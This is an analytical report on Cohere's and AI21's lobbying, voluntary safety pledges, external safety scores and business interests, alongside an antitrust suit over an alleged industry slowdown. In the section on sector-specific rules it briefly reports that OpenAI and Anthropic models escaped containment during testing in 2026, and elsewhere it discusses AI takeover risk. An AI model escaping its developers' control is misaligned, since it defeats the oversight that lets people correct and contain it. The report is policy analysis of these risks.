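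Evaluators have written independence rules for themselves through their association, the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman (2026) examined these rules in December in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* and found that their check on employment misses people who recently worked for the company under evaluation or have a job offer from it. An evaluator has to disclose that a competitor owns part of it, but the rules don't expressly forbid a competitor to control it. The rules also don't address the fear of losing access to models in future, which may be the strongest pressure on an organisation that exists to examine them. These gaps matter even without evidence that any evaluator has given in to the pressures.

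An independent evaluator could confirm that a laboratory spent three months testing a model before training the next one, and could count the hours its chips spent on testing and on training. Even a completely independent evaluator could not confirm that the model was safe after testing, for the reasons Cotra gives, but the easier check is enough to judge whether laboratories are acting as a cartel. A delay does what Amodei promised if the laboratory's researchers spend it fixing faults that the evaluators can describe in public, but not if the laboratory is holding back a finished model until a competitor is ready.

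### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. The plaintiffs are bringing a class action on behalf of themselves and other customers. They say the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want an injunction and three times their losses in damages.

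Stan reports that the complaint relies on press reports and on what named executives said in public. It contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other companies' replies as acceptance. They argue that his remark about needing a waiver shows that the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows intent. These are allegations, and the companies may answer that praising an idea is not the same as agreeing to carry it out. The public evidence looks weakest against SpaceXAI, since Musk's reply was three words long and Lehane named only Anthropic and Google DeepMind as OpenAI's partners.

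The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that competitors can't defend such an agreement by arguing that competition is harmful, and that anyone who believes this should ask Congress to change the law. By that reasoning, even a sincere agreement to slow down could be illegal.

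Fortune reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or any agency to regulate AI. The suit is therefore narrower than Gomez's essay, in which he objects to both the request for an exemption and any private deal.

Some lawyers think current antitrust law discourages useful cooperation. An analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, quotes a leading AI company as saying it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if its closest competitors verifiably did the same. The analysis treats such a pause as the hardest case for antitrust law. Another Lawfare article suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could help without new legislation. They could announce that they would judge good-faith safety research under the "rule of reason", which weighs its benefits against its harm to competition,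 instead of treating it as automatically illegal, as price-fixing is.

Such guidance would protect laboratories that share a method for detecting deception in their models. An agreed speed limit is much closer to what the engineers did, and it would probably need an act of Congress or a regulator's order. The court had apparently not ruled on any of this by early December 2026. Each laboratory can still slow down on its own, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing part of their training since the summer's incidents.

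## What the companies have asked of governments and promised them

Gomez accuses the largest laboratories of using fear to get the rules they want. Cohere, too, has spent more than three years asking governments for rules, contracts and money, and it has signed commitments about some of the dangers its founders play down. AI21 has asked for and promised governments less than Cohere has.

### Rules for companies and rules for consumers

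In July 2023 Gomez thought AI regulation was too vague rather than too strict. He told Axios, in *What they're saying*, that the picture was "so fuzzy" and that he would love to see clear guardrails. He also thought people had a right to know whether a human or a machine had written what they were reading, and that nobody should be able to use a bot to impersonate a person. Cohere has acted on this by joining a 2026 code on the transparency of AI-generated content, according to the European Commission.

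Two months later, just after Cohere had signed voluntary commitments at the White House, Gomez told Axios that enterprise AI and consumer AI need different rules. He argued that the public may not understand the technology, whereas an organisation that deploys it usually employs some people who do. Such an organisation, he said, needs protection against leaks of its data. He also wanted guidelines on the safeguards required for particular uses, such as medicine and law, so that Cohere and its customers would "feel comfortable actually pressing the button on deployment".

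Guidelines of this kind could help both patients and Cohere's sales. A hospital's lawyers may block a useful tool because nobody has told them which precautions are enough, which an official list would do. But the line between enterprise and consumer AI is less clear than Gomez made it sound. A bank may have experts on its staff, but the person harmed by a faulty loan decision is usually a member of the public. Rules for each use deal with this problem better than rules based on who bought the software.

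Cohere made more formal requests on 22 October 2023, in a written statement for the AI forums that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, was holding in the American Senate. In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), the company asked for sector-specific principles, with duties proportionate to a company's "scale and sophistication". It also wanted the government to encourage standard tests of qualities such as accuracy, robustness and fairness. It added that regulators might "eventually" evaluate models formally, but that the field was still immature. Cohere has rarely come closer in public to asking for a binding safety duty.

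Sector-specific rules suit the dangers Cohere's founders stress. A health regulator, for example, is well placed to prevent bad diagnoses. Such rules would do much less about loss of control, which could begin before a model has any customers. When OpenAI and Anthropic failed to contain their models in 2026, the models were still in testing, so no regulator of hospitals or banks would have been responsible.

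### A "convenient distraction for incumbents"

In the same statement, Cohere told the senators that stoking existential fear had been a distraction, and that "one might argue" it was a convenient one for incumbents. The company had hinted at the charge of self-interest almost three years before Gomez made it at length in his September 2026 essay. He can't have invented it in response to that month's warnings, though they gave him a much better occasion to make it.

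Cohere then asked for help that would favour companies like itself. It wanted federal agencies to buy AI from newcomers instead of from the winners of earlier technology cycles, and public bodies to disclose how their purchases supported a diverse industry. It also suggested tax credits for businesses that bought AI from "emerging market participants". It argued that some of these measures would help prevent regulatory capture, because regulation usually burdens new firms more.

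The argument about costs is sound. Spending $2 million a year to comply with a rule would take 2% of the revenue of a company with sales of $100 million, but only 0.002% for one with sales of $100 billion. Still, a tax credit for Cohere's customers also favours a particular group of firms. It is easier to defend than a privilege for the market leaders, since it should increase competition, but that defence gets weaker as the newcomers grow.

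### Procurement and lobbying

Canada's lobbying register is the best record of what Cohere has sought since then. Hemmadi (2025), in *Cohere is going big in Ottawa as government attempts major AI push*, counted 45 contacts with federal officials between January and mid-September 2025. Fourteen concerned procurement, including two in July about updating the government's buying policies. By the summer of 2026, Lobbied Canada's *Cohere*, a page that republishes data from the register, showed 144 communications in the past year. The two counts may use different methods, but the monthly rate seems to have more than doubled.

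Besides procurement, the subjects included online harms, the competitiveness of Canada's AI industry, and money for computing from the 2025 federal budget. Cohere also offered its expertise to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. According to the Investigative Journalism Foundation, a Canadian news organisation, Cohere registered to lobby nine public bodies, including the Prime Minister's Office, about Canada's leadership on AI and its role at the G7 summit.

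One of the subjects was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a proposed Canadian law in Bill C-27 that failed to pass in the last Parliament. Hemmadi reports that Cohere lobbied the branch of the industry department that drafts such legislation. But the register doesn't show whether the company wanted the bill passed, amended or dropped, and a search found no public statement of its position. Cohere signed Canada's voluntary code for developers of generative AI on 27 September 2023, according to the Government of Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024). Signing the code doesn't show its position on the bill either, because a company can support a voluntary code as a step towards a law or as a substitute for one.

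The records elsewhere are thinner. An American registration in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Cohere Inc* lists the House of Representatives and the National Security Council, and describes the subject only as "Issues related to Artificial Intelligence". No entry for Cohere turned up in the European Union's register. The only total comes from the Investigative Journalism Foundation, which reported that Cohere had spent about $1 million on lobbying in Canada, the United States, Europe and Britain since 2023. It didn't break the total down by place or subject, so the figure doesn't show how much went on safety rules and how much on winning customers.

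Lobbying governments and selling to them overlap at Cohere. Hemmadi reports that the company's advertisement for its first Ottawa-based lobbyist listed "policy advocacy and procurement strategy" among the duties. Another Cohere advertisement for a policy job listed experience supporting public-sector sales as desirable. This is not improper, but it means that a government may be discussing AI policy with a company that is also trying to sell it AI.

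### Memoranda and public money

Cohere signed three agreements with governments within a year. The first was with Britain, on 16 June 2025. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), they agreed to explore the use of AI in public services and defence. They also agreed to explore possible research with the AI Security Institute on models' capabilities and technical safeguards. The memorandum is not legally binding and leaves later purchasing decisions open.

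Canada's federal government followed on 19 August 2025. Ministers signed a memorandum to explore using Cohere's technology across the public service and to help Canada export AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025). The memorandum isn't binding either. When the partnership first became public in June, Cohere said it would also involve research with the Canadian AI Safety Institute on AI's practical risks, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*. *Cohere signs exploratory AI agreement with Québec government* (McLauchlan, 2026) describes a memorandum of 9 June 2026 with the province on the possible use of AI in its public service.

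On 29 October 2026 the federal government went much further, announcing that it would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere. In return, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), the company promised to create at least 1,000 technical jobs by 2030, spend at least C$1.7 billion on more computing infrastructure in Canada, and stay incorporated and based there. It also promised research partnerships and opportunities for students.

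The only promise about safety was to "keep working with" the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The government will pay in stages and check Cohere's progress, but officials can count jobs far more easily than they can judge whether this cooperation has made a model safer. The investment also gives the government a conflict of interest, because it will own part of Cohere and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, has been developing a new framework to regulate AI companies.

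None of this money or business depends on extinction being unlikely. A minister who feared AI might still want a Canadian company that the country's own safety institute could examine. But that minister would probably have asked for more in return, such as tests before each release or the right to block a release.

### The G7 appeal for sovereign AI

Gomez made his largest request in June 2026, around the G7 summit in France. The United States had just cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, and he argued in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice* (Gomez, 2026) that countries could no longer afford to rent their AI from a few central providers. He proposed three tests of whether a country controls the AI it uses:

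1. It can adapt the model to its own needs and decide when updates happen.
2. Its data stay on infrastructure inside the country, and no outside company can reach the systems remotely.
3. It can move the system to other machines and keep it running if the provider's services stop.

These are sensible tests for a hospital network or a defence ministry, and they also describe the private deployments that Cohere sells. Cohere's own publicly funded computing project does less well on the second test. The company received up to C$240 million in federal money for the project, and *Strategic Response Fund*, a statement from Canada's industry department (ISED), says that CoreWeave is building and operating the data centre. The data centre is in Ontario, but CoreWeave is a New Jersey company (The Logic, 2025).

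Gomez accepts that few countries can own everything. He told Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, that each country needs a champion that controls its infrastructure, and that "we have to back champions and not spread our bets." He said democracies should otherwise share capacity through alliances.

In 2023 his company had asked Washington to do nearly the opposite and spread its purchases among more suppliers. He could answer that several national champions would still give the world more choice than three or four American companies. But he also warned Nolan against systems with a "single point of failure", and a country would create one if its banks and ministries all ran the same champion's model. They could keep their copies running if the champion went bankrupt, but any flaw in the model would be in every copy.

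Gomez also wanted democracies to deploy AI faster. In French Tech Journal's *AI Pioneer Aidan Gomez Warns Democracies Are Losing the AI Race*, he recalled broad agreement at a G7 lunch that they should do so and coordinate on AI's dangers, with child safety and cyberattacks as the obvious examples. He thought the country with the second most powerful language models should be a democracy, and complained that it currently isn't.

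This part of the campaign fits a rejection of extinction fears better than any other part. Having more democracies near the front of the race reduces dependence on America and China, but each new competitor also makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach, which matters if a takeover is a real possibility. Every pair of companies would have to trust each other, and going from four companies to eight raises the number of pairs from six to 28.

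### The open-weight letter

In July 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, published a letter in support of open-weight models. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the letter started with 25 signatories and had more than 50 by 25 July, when Cohere announced it had signed. The signatories wanted a more competitive and accessible American AI economy. They objected to companies copying American models by training new ones on their answers, but asked for targeted legal remedies instead of restrictions on open models. Frosst's reason for signing was that the people who use the technology should control it, since otherwise it was "just another piece of tech oligarchy control".

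Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also signed, joining Cohere in opposing limits that would have hurt smaller developers. Anthropic was the one major exception. Seven weeks later, Gomez accused Silicon Valley's dominant companies, several of which had signed, of wanting a cartel. Their signatures don't disprove his charge, because a company can support competition in one market and restrain it in another, but they show that the big laboratories don't always want rules that keep others out.

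Cohere practises what the letter recommends. It has released Command A+, its most powerful model at the time of the letter, with open weights. Anyone can inspect such a model, and the people who depend on it can't have it taken away. This also means that Cohere can't withdraw the model if someone discovers a dangerous use, or screen the people who use it.

Gomez once took this problem seriously. He told Axios in September 2023 that a lot of what "bad actors could do with open source models is very real", though he added that much of the talk about it was a distraction. A developer can reconcile the two positions by testing each model before release and withholding any that would help criminals too much. Command A+ may well be far too weak to cause concern. But Cohere has to decide in advance how capable a model can be and still be released, and its 2025 framework set no such limit for biological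 weapons or autonomy.

### Shoham's advice to Israel

Few requests from AI21 are on record. Shoham advises Israel's national AI programme, which had a total approved budget of one billion shekels when Globes interviewed him in March 2025. He called this tiny and said "ten times more" was needed. He said so "humbly", because Israel's resources are limited and it was not his place to set national priorities.

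He wanted much of the effort to go into people. By his count, fewer than 100 researchers at Israeli universities worked on the core of AI, about as many as at Stanford alone, and he thought the country needed at least twice that number. Israel could never match the United States or the Gulf states in chips, so he wanted it to secure computing power through foreign partners and excel at algorithms. He admired France, where President Macron had found the money and raised the country's profile. He also thought professionals should lead such a programme, free from bureaucratic constraints and politics.

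In the interview, Shoham didn't ask for lighter regulation or for any safety rules, and a search found no other position of his or AI21's on how governments should regulate AI. When he spoke of doing without bureaucracy, he was talking about how to run a research programme. A larger budget could pay for work on the voice and face cloning that keeps him awake at night, though he didn't propose that. His request for ten times the money fits his doubts about extinction, but many scientists who don't share those doubts would also like such an increase.

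### Promises about severe risks

Cohere has gone much further than AI21 in making promises. All of the pledges in this table are voluntary.

| Pledge | When Cohere joined | What signatories promise about severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | September 2023 | To test new models for risks that include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy |
| Canada's code for generative AI | September 2023 | General duties on safety, robustness and human oversight |
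| Seoul frontier safety commitments | May 2024 | To set thresholds for intolerable risk, and hold back any model they can't keep below them |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | July 2025 or later | Detailed risk management, but only for the most advanced models |

The White House commitments are the hardest to reconcile with the founders' views. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the scope of the commitments changed. The first seven companies, which signed in July 2023, made promises about models more powerful than any then available. When Cohere and seven others signed in September, the promises covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one, so Cohere's models didn't have to match GPT-4 for the pledge to apply to them.

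Less than six weeks after signing, Cohere told the Senate forum that existential fear was a distraction. In the same document it boasted of being the only developer of large language models to have signed both the American and the Canadian commitments. These positions were consistent, since a company can test for a danger and still think people talk about it too much. Cohere's framework of February 2025 is harder to defend, because it set autonomy aside, saying that research into it was immature, although the company had promised in 2023 to test for it.

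The UK government published the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* names Cohere among the first companies to agree to them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that signatories have to assess their models' risks before deployment and set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They promise "not to develop or deploy" a model if they can't keep it below the thresholds.

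The pledge is a promise to stop under conditions each company defines for itself. Four weeks later, Gomez told the audience at Collision that he didn't think the story of an AI takeover was true. The two positions are consistent if the severe risks he had in mind were cyberattacks and engineered plagues. But the pledge also requires each company to state its limits, and Cohere's "bright line" for releasing models doesn't state any for new abilities.

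Cohere's signature on the European code reveals less. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing it gives companies a simple way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether they sign or not. The safety and security chapter applies only to models that the Act treats as a systemic risk.

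Cohere may not have accepted the third chapter. The Commission lists the company without reservation, but it does the same for Aleph Alpha, a German company that Cohere agreed to buy in April 2026. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*, reported that Aleph Alpha intended to endorse only the chapters on transparency and copyright.

AI21 did not sign the White House, Seoul or European commitments. Its best-known public promise is still the deployment principles it published with Cohere and OpenAI in 2022. There is no evidence either way on whether it was invited to sign the later commitments or refused to.

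Cohere may have signed partly because governments are potential customers and signing requires little of a company. It may also have been sincere. Gomez has supported research on existential risks, and a promise to test for them fits with that. The company's later actions are the best way to distinguish the two explanations.

### How outsiders have scored the two companies

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had done what it promised. Cohere scored 13 out of 30 (about 43%). The average for the 16 signatories was 53%, and OpenAI came first with 83%. Cohere's score was close to the 45% average of the group that signed alongside it in September 2023.

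Four of the 13 points were for marking AI-generated sound and images, and many companies earned them simply because they produced neither. Cohere was probably one of them, since its main models wrote text. It scored zero on protecting its models' weights from theft, as did ten other companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they tested for every kind of risk named in the pledge, so Cohere had published no such evidence on the dangers most relevant to extinction. The researchers note that a company may keep a promise without publishing proof, and there are good reasons to be discreet about security.

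The non-profit SaferAI gave a harsher verdict. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published after Seoul against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Cohere came last with 8%. Anthropic came first, but with only 34%, and a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every point would have reached 54%.

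Cohere got 7% for identifying risks, 5% for analysing them, 12% for its plans to reduce them and 7% for governance. Its plans to reduce risks scored higher than those of three other companies, including xAI. The total is low partly because the criteria were written for catastrophic risks, while Cohere chose to concentrate on harms such as discrimination and insecure code. That can't explain the governance score, which covers who makes the decisions, who audits them and what the company tells the public. A company that worried only about biased hiring software would still need to do these things well.

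Stelling and colleagues graded companies on their documents, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. They acknowledge that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Cohere did publish a framework, while eight of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not by late 2025.

The only assessments that include AI21 measure openness. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) measured how much ten developers disclosed about their main models. AI21 scored zero for disclosure of its training data, computing power and methods. It later improved a great deal. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), it scored more than one standard deviation above the average of about 41 out of 100, although IBM was far ahead of every other company with 95.

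| Assessment | What it measures | Cohere | AI21 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, October 2023 | Disclosure of a model's risks | 29% | 29% | Average 24% |
| *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, October 2023 | Disclosure of steps to reduce them | 20% | 0% | Average 26% |
| Wang and colleagues, August 2025 | Public evidence of keeping the White House commitments | 43% | Did not sign | Average 53% |
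| Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | Quality of the safety framework | 8% | Not assessed | Median 18% |
| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, December 2025 | Disclosure overall | No score found | Well above average | Average 41% |

Transparency lets customers and researchers check a company's claims, which matters for a business that sells reliability. But a high transparency score doesn't make a model safe, since a company can openly report that it has done very little testing. AI21's good result is already out of date, because five months after the index appeared, the company announced that it would stop selling language models on their own.

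## How the views fit the companies' business interests

Cohere and AI21 earn money when cautious organisations decide to trust AI, so their founders' doubts that AI will cause human extinction suit both companies. Talking about most of the dangers the founders prefer to discuss suits the business too. Commercial interest may have shaped their beliefs, but they may also have chosen this business because of what they already thought about AI.

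### Cohere's customers and money

Cohere (2026) calls itself a provider of "sovereign AI for regulated industries and governments". According to *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026), its customers include the Canadian banks RBC and TD, the telecoms company Bell Canada, the accounting firm PwC and Fujitsu. In October 2026 it had 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year earlier. That implies about 15 in 2025, surprisingly few for a company founded in 2019, so Cohere may be counting only one kind of customer.

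Cohere says its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current contracts, grew by more than 165% in the year to September. The dollar amount is less certain. In May, Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* put it at about $200 million. *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a short report on the Chinese financial site 中财网, gave $240 million in September.

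On 29 October Cohere announced the first part of a funding round that it hopes will reach C$7 billion, or about US$5 billion. Dina cites a Bloomberg estimate that the company was worth $20.5 billion before the new money, roughly three times its value a year earlier. Cohere's own figure of C$35.7 billion appears to include the new money. The Canadian government would contribute up to $1.14 billion, almost a quarter of the full round.

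Cohere's value of $20.5 billion is about 85 times its yearly revenue of $240 million, so investors are paying mostly for sales it has yet to make. Anything that made banks and ministries hesitate to buy AI would hurt the company badly.

The companies of Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl, are leading the round with $600 million. Schwarz was already a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha when Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their partnership in April (Goldman, 2026, *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*). They signed a definitive agreement on 16 September. Cohere said the combined company would keep the name Cohere, employ more than 1,000 people and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. The deal still needed final approval from regulators, and no report of its completion had appeared by early December.

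Cohere and Aleph Alpha agreed to merge in a deal reported at $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). The host of Newcomer Pod thought Aleph Alpha made up about 10% of the combined business, or about $2 billion. Yet 中财网 reports that Aleph Alpha's revenue in 2023 was less than €1 million and that it has moved away from building frontier models. Cohere is probably paying for a position in Germany, where Aleph Alpha has long worked with the public sector and Schwarz can supply computing power through its cloud business. That position is valuable mainly if governments keep wanting AI that doesn't come from America or China.

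In June 2026, Gomez told Newcomer Pod, "We're not trying to compete at the very frontier," and called the contest to spend the most money "a losing race". He thought most companies were still catching up with models one or two years old, so they needed cheaper models that Cohere could adapt to their work. By October, new money was to support Cohere's ambition to build frontier models as an alternative to the American and Chinese leaders, according to Telecompaper's *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE*. The two strategies are compatible if Cohere means to stay a step behind the very best models, but the emphasis had changed in four months.

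### AI21 after the layoffs

AI21 had raised $336 million when Shoham spoke to Globes in March 2025, and Calcalist gave the same total in July 2026. Meir Orbach's Hebrew article *אחרי פיטורים של יותר מ-60% מהעובדים* (2026) gives a total of $636 million, but this includes a $300 million round that Calcalist says never materialised. Investors last valued the company in 2023, at $1.4 billion. According to Calcalist, talks with Nvidia at a reported $2 billion to $3 billion came to nothing.

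Industry estimates put AI21's revenue below $50 million a year for several years. The company now has about 70 employees. Calcalist's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul* reports that AI21 has signed contracts worth tens of millions of dollars for its Maestro system, including one with Nebius, and that the website builder Wix will run some of its work on Maestro. Calcalist's sources believed Nebius was mainly paying for AI21's engineers, but AI21 called the deal a commercial partnership.

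An earlier AI21 customer also had ties to the company. Globes reported in August 2026 that Shashua, then AI21's chairman, controls One Zero, the digital bank that Shoham had cited as an example of the language model's reliability. One Zero may have been happy with the model, but its use of it is weaker evidence of quality than an unconnected bank's would be.

### What each policy would cost or earn them

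The table sets out how different policies and moods would probably affect the two companies, judging by how they make money.

| Policy or mood | Cohere | AI21 |
|---|---|---|
| A pause on frontier models only | Gain while it stays behind the frontier, loss if it reaches it | Probably a gain |
| A pause on training any new model | Loss | Loss |
| Licences for the largest developers | Small cost now, more as it grows | Little effect |
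| A ban on releasing powerful open-weight models | Mixed | Probably a loss |
| Buyers who fear errors, leaks or foreign control | Gain | Gain |
| Buyers who fear AI as a whole | Loss | Loss |

A pause on frontier models would have suited Cohere as Gomez described it in June. If customers are up to two years behind the best models, Cohere could have kept selling to them while its stronger competitors were stopped from building better ones. A pause would suit Cohere less once it had spent its investors' money building its own frontier models. AI21 would probably gain, because Maestro helps customers get more out of other companies' models, and they would have more reason to pay for that if those models stopped improving. A ban on all training would hurt both companies, since Cohere adapts models for its customers and AI21 now promises its customers specialised ones.

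The cost of a licensing regime would depend on its thresholds. One threshold for the heaviest duties in California's SB 53 is annual revenue of $500 million. Cohere would pass it in about nine months if its revenue started at $240 million and grew by 165% a year. But a licence might also help Cohere by reassuring hospitals and banks. AI21 no longer sells language models on their own, so licences for developers would matter less to it. Rules for organisations that use AI agents might bring it customers, because Maestro logs each step.

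Limits on open-weight models would stop Cohere from publishing its best ones, but would also remove some cheap competition. Gomez told Newcomer Pod that open models look cheap but are expensive to run. He compared them with free database software, which most companies pay a supplier to manage. A rule requiring developers to keep control of every copy of a model would be far worse for Cohere, because private deployment puts a copy on the customer's machines. AI21 would lose some of the models Maestro can choose from, including some of the cheapest.

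### The fears that help sales

Buyers' fears can help or hurt these companies, depending on the fear. A bank that worries about leaks has a reason to choose private deployment, and a ministry that worries about the US government has a reason to choose a Canadian or German supplier. But a bank that thinks AI might escape human control may delay buying it.

Cohere's founders mostly stress fears that help its business. Frosst has put data privacy and security at the top of his list of real risks. Gomez stresses the risk of depending on a few American companies, and he told Newcomer Pod that the export ban on Anthropic's models was "exactly the scenario that we have been warning against". He also talks more about cyberattacks than he used to, and Cohere has signed a letter of intent to buy AISLE, a cybersecurity company, to "advance cyber-resilient sovereign AI".

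Shoham's remarks fit his company's interests even more closely. About a week before his interview with Globes, AI21 launched Maestro, a commercial system meant to add oversight to models and make them more reliable. In the interview, he said that models would "always have some degree of inaccuracy" and concluded that the industry lacked such a system.

Neither company sells protection against everything its founders worry about. Maestro does nothing about the cloned voices that worry Shoham, and private deployment makes biological misuse harder to detect. Gomez's concern about jobs is awkward for a company that sells automation. In the interview where he raised it, he also said that most work inside established companies has nothing to do with software and predicted that machines would do all of it. That prediction could help Cohere sell its products, but Gomez had little commercial reason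 to add that governments should plan for large numbers of people losing their jobs.

### Whether interest shaped the beliefs

If business interests shaped the founders' beliefs, their statements should change when their companies' needs change, and they should rarely take positions that could cost their companies money.

Gomez's remarks about the frontier fit Cohere's business interests well. Goldman wrote in April that Cohere had struggled to keep pace with American companies that spent billions on talent, chips and data centres. A company that can't afford to compete at the frontier has an obvious reason to tell customers they don't need frontier models. Once Cohere had the money, it wanted to build them after all. This is good evidence that its claims about what customers need depend on its finances, though it doesn't show that Gomez's views on extinction do.

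His argument about extinction has also changed in a way that fits his company's business interests. He has largely stopped arguing that AI is far from surpassing people, but he still dismisses the idea of an AI takeover, so something else must be supporting that conclusion. It could be those business interests, another argument that he hasn't made in public, or stubbornness.

However, Gomez has opposed slowdowns that might have helped Cohere compete. Cohere had nothing as powerful as GPT-4 in March 2023, so it could have spent the proposed six-month pause catching up, but Gomez dismissed the pause as impractical. In September 2026 he attacked a slowdown among the leading companies that might have given Cohere another chance to catch up. A founder who cared only about short-term competition should have welcomed both. He may have been thinking of his longer-term interests, since talk of a pause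 might frighten customers or lead to rules that later applied to Cohere too. But self-interest defined that broadly could explain support for a pause as well as opposition to it, so his opposition is weak evidence of self-interest.

AI21 has changed its business focus four times, but Shoham's only known statement on extinction dates from March 2025, when the company still sold language models as standalone products. There is no later statement to show whether his view changed once AI21 stopped depending on those sales. Saying now that the danger had grown would support the interest explanation, while repeating his old view would count slightly against it.

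### Whether the beliefs came first

The founders may instead have started their companies because they already thought AI was safe enough to sell. Someone who expected language models to cause human extinction would presumably hesitate to found a company like Cohere.

The best evidence of whether business interests shaped these views would be statements from before the companies existed, but there are hardly any. Gomez's first known remarks on extinction came in June 2023, four years after he founded Cohere, and Frosst's came a year later. For Shoham, there is one weak piece of evidence. He sat on the committee of Stanford University's long-running study of AI when it commissioned a report published in 2016, the year before AI21 began. The report found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Shoham didn't help write it, and "imminent" didn't rule out later dangers,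 but the conclusion resembles the one he gave in 2025.

People's beliefs about extinction also don't determine what business they go into. The founders of Anthropic thought advanced AI could be catastrophic and started a company to build it, partly because they thought somebody more careful should lead its development. So even if Gomez had said AI was harmless before he co-founded Cohere, that would show only that he already held the belief then.

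### Whether one judgement explains both

A third possibility is that the same view of the technology led to both the business and the doubts about extinction. An engineer might have concluded in 2022 that language models were useful, unreliable and unlikely ever to think for themselves. That engineer could sensibly sell them to banks with plenty of checks attached and also find talk of an AI takeover far-fetched, without either influencing the other.

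Shoham's belief that models will always make mistakes explains both his doubts about Hinton's warnings and his choice to work on reliability. He left crowd-pleasing chatbots to others, and told Globes that AI21 had no wish to throw "every piece of data we can find" at a mass of processors and see what happened. He admitted that chatbots had helped competitors build their brands and value, and wasn't sure whether AI21 had been wrong to do without one.

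This explanation fits Frosst almost as well, because he still believes language models have fundamental limits, even as AI has improved. It now fits Gomez less well. If a belief in those limits had led him to sell modest business tools and to dismiss the risk of an AI takeover, changing his mind about AGI should have made him reconsider both. Instead, he has become more ambitious about what Cohere can build but no more worried about a takeover.

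Both explanations may apply. A technical judgement might have led Frosst to Cohere, and seven years of selling to nervous customers might then have made him more confident in it. Outsiders can't tell from interviews alone how much each contributed, and Frosst might not be able to either.

### People with other interests

OpenAI and Anthropic were already raising billions of dollars a year when Shoham spoke to Globes, and the heads of both companies had signed the statement on extinction. A financial stake in AI therefore doesn't by itself lead an executive to play down the danger. Different companies may still profit from different messages. A warning could advertise the power of the strongest models, while reassurance could help a company that sells older capabilities to banks. This explanation is plausible, but it can be tested only if the people making it say beforehand which companies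 should warn and which should reassure. Otherwise they could treat anything Amodei or Gomez said, whether alarmed or calm, as proof of self-interest.

Microsoft is a poor fit for the claim that companies selling to other businesses will reassure them. It sells software to businesses, yet its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, both signed the one-sentence statement in 2023. Horvitz had also served with Shoham on the Stanford committee, so two people with a similar view of the field in 2016 ended up on different sides. Microsoft is an imperfect test because it had invested heavily in OpenAI by then. Anthropic is a better one because it also earns most of its revenue from businesses. Its warnings don't seem to have driven those customers away, so Cohere may have less to lose from frightened customers than it appears.

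Many people reject extinction fears without having a company to protect. The three Montreal academics who joined a Google vice president in criticizing the statement did not depend on selling models to banks. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, most of whom had no career in AI to defend, also thought extinction very unlikely. Because people can reach Gomez's conclusion without his business motive, it is harder to infer the motive from the conclusion, but the motive may still have influenced him.

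Shashua is probably the most revealing case, because he chaired AI21 for more than two years while building up doubleAI, his superintelligence venture. AI21 needed customers who thought AI was useful but unreliable, while doubleAI needed investors who thought AI would soon outdo the best scientists. His optimism about AI in science suits doubleAI, but Globes reports that he has put most of his working time into the company, which suggests that his optimism is sincere. Nvidia has invested in both companies, so at least one investor saw no need to choose between these views.

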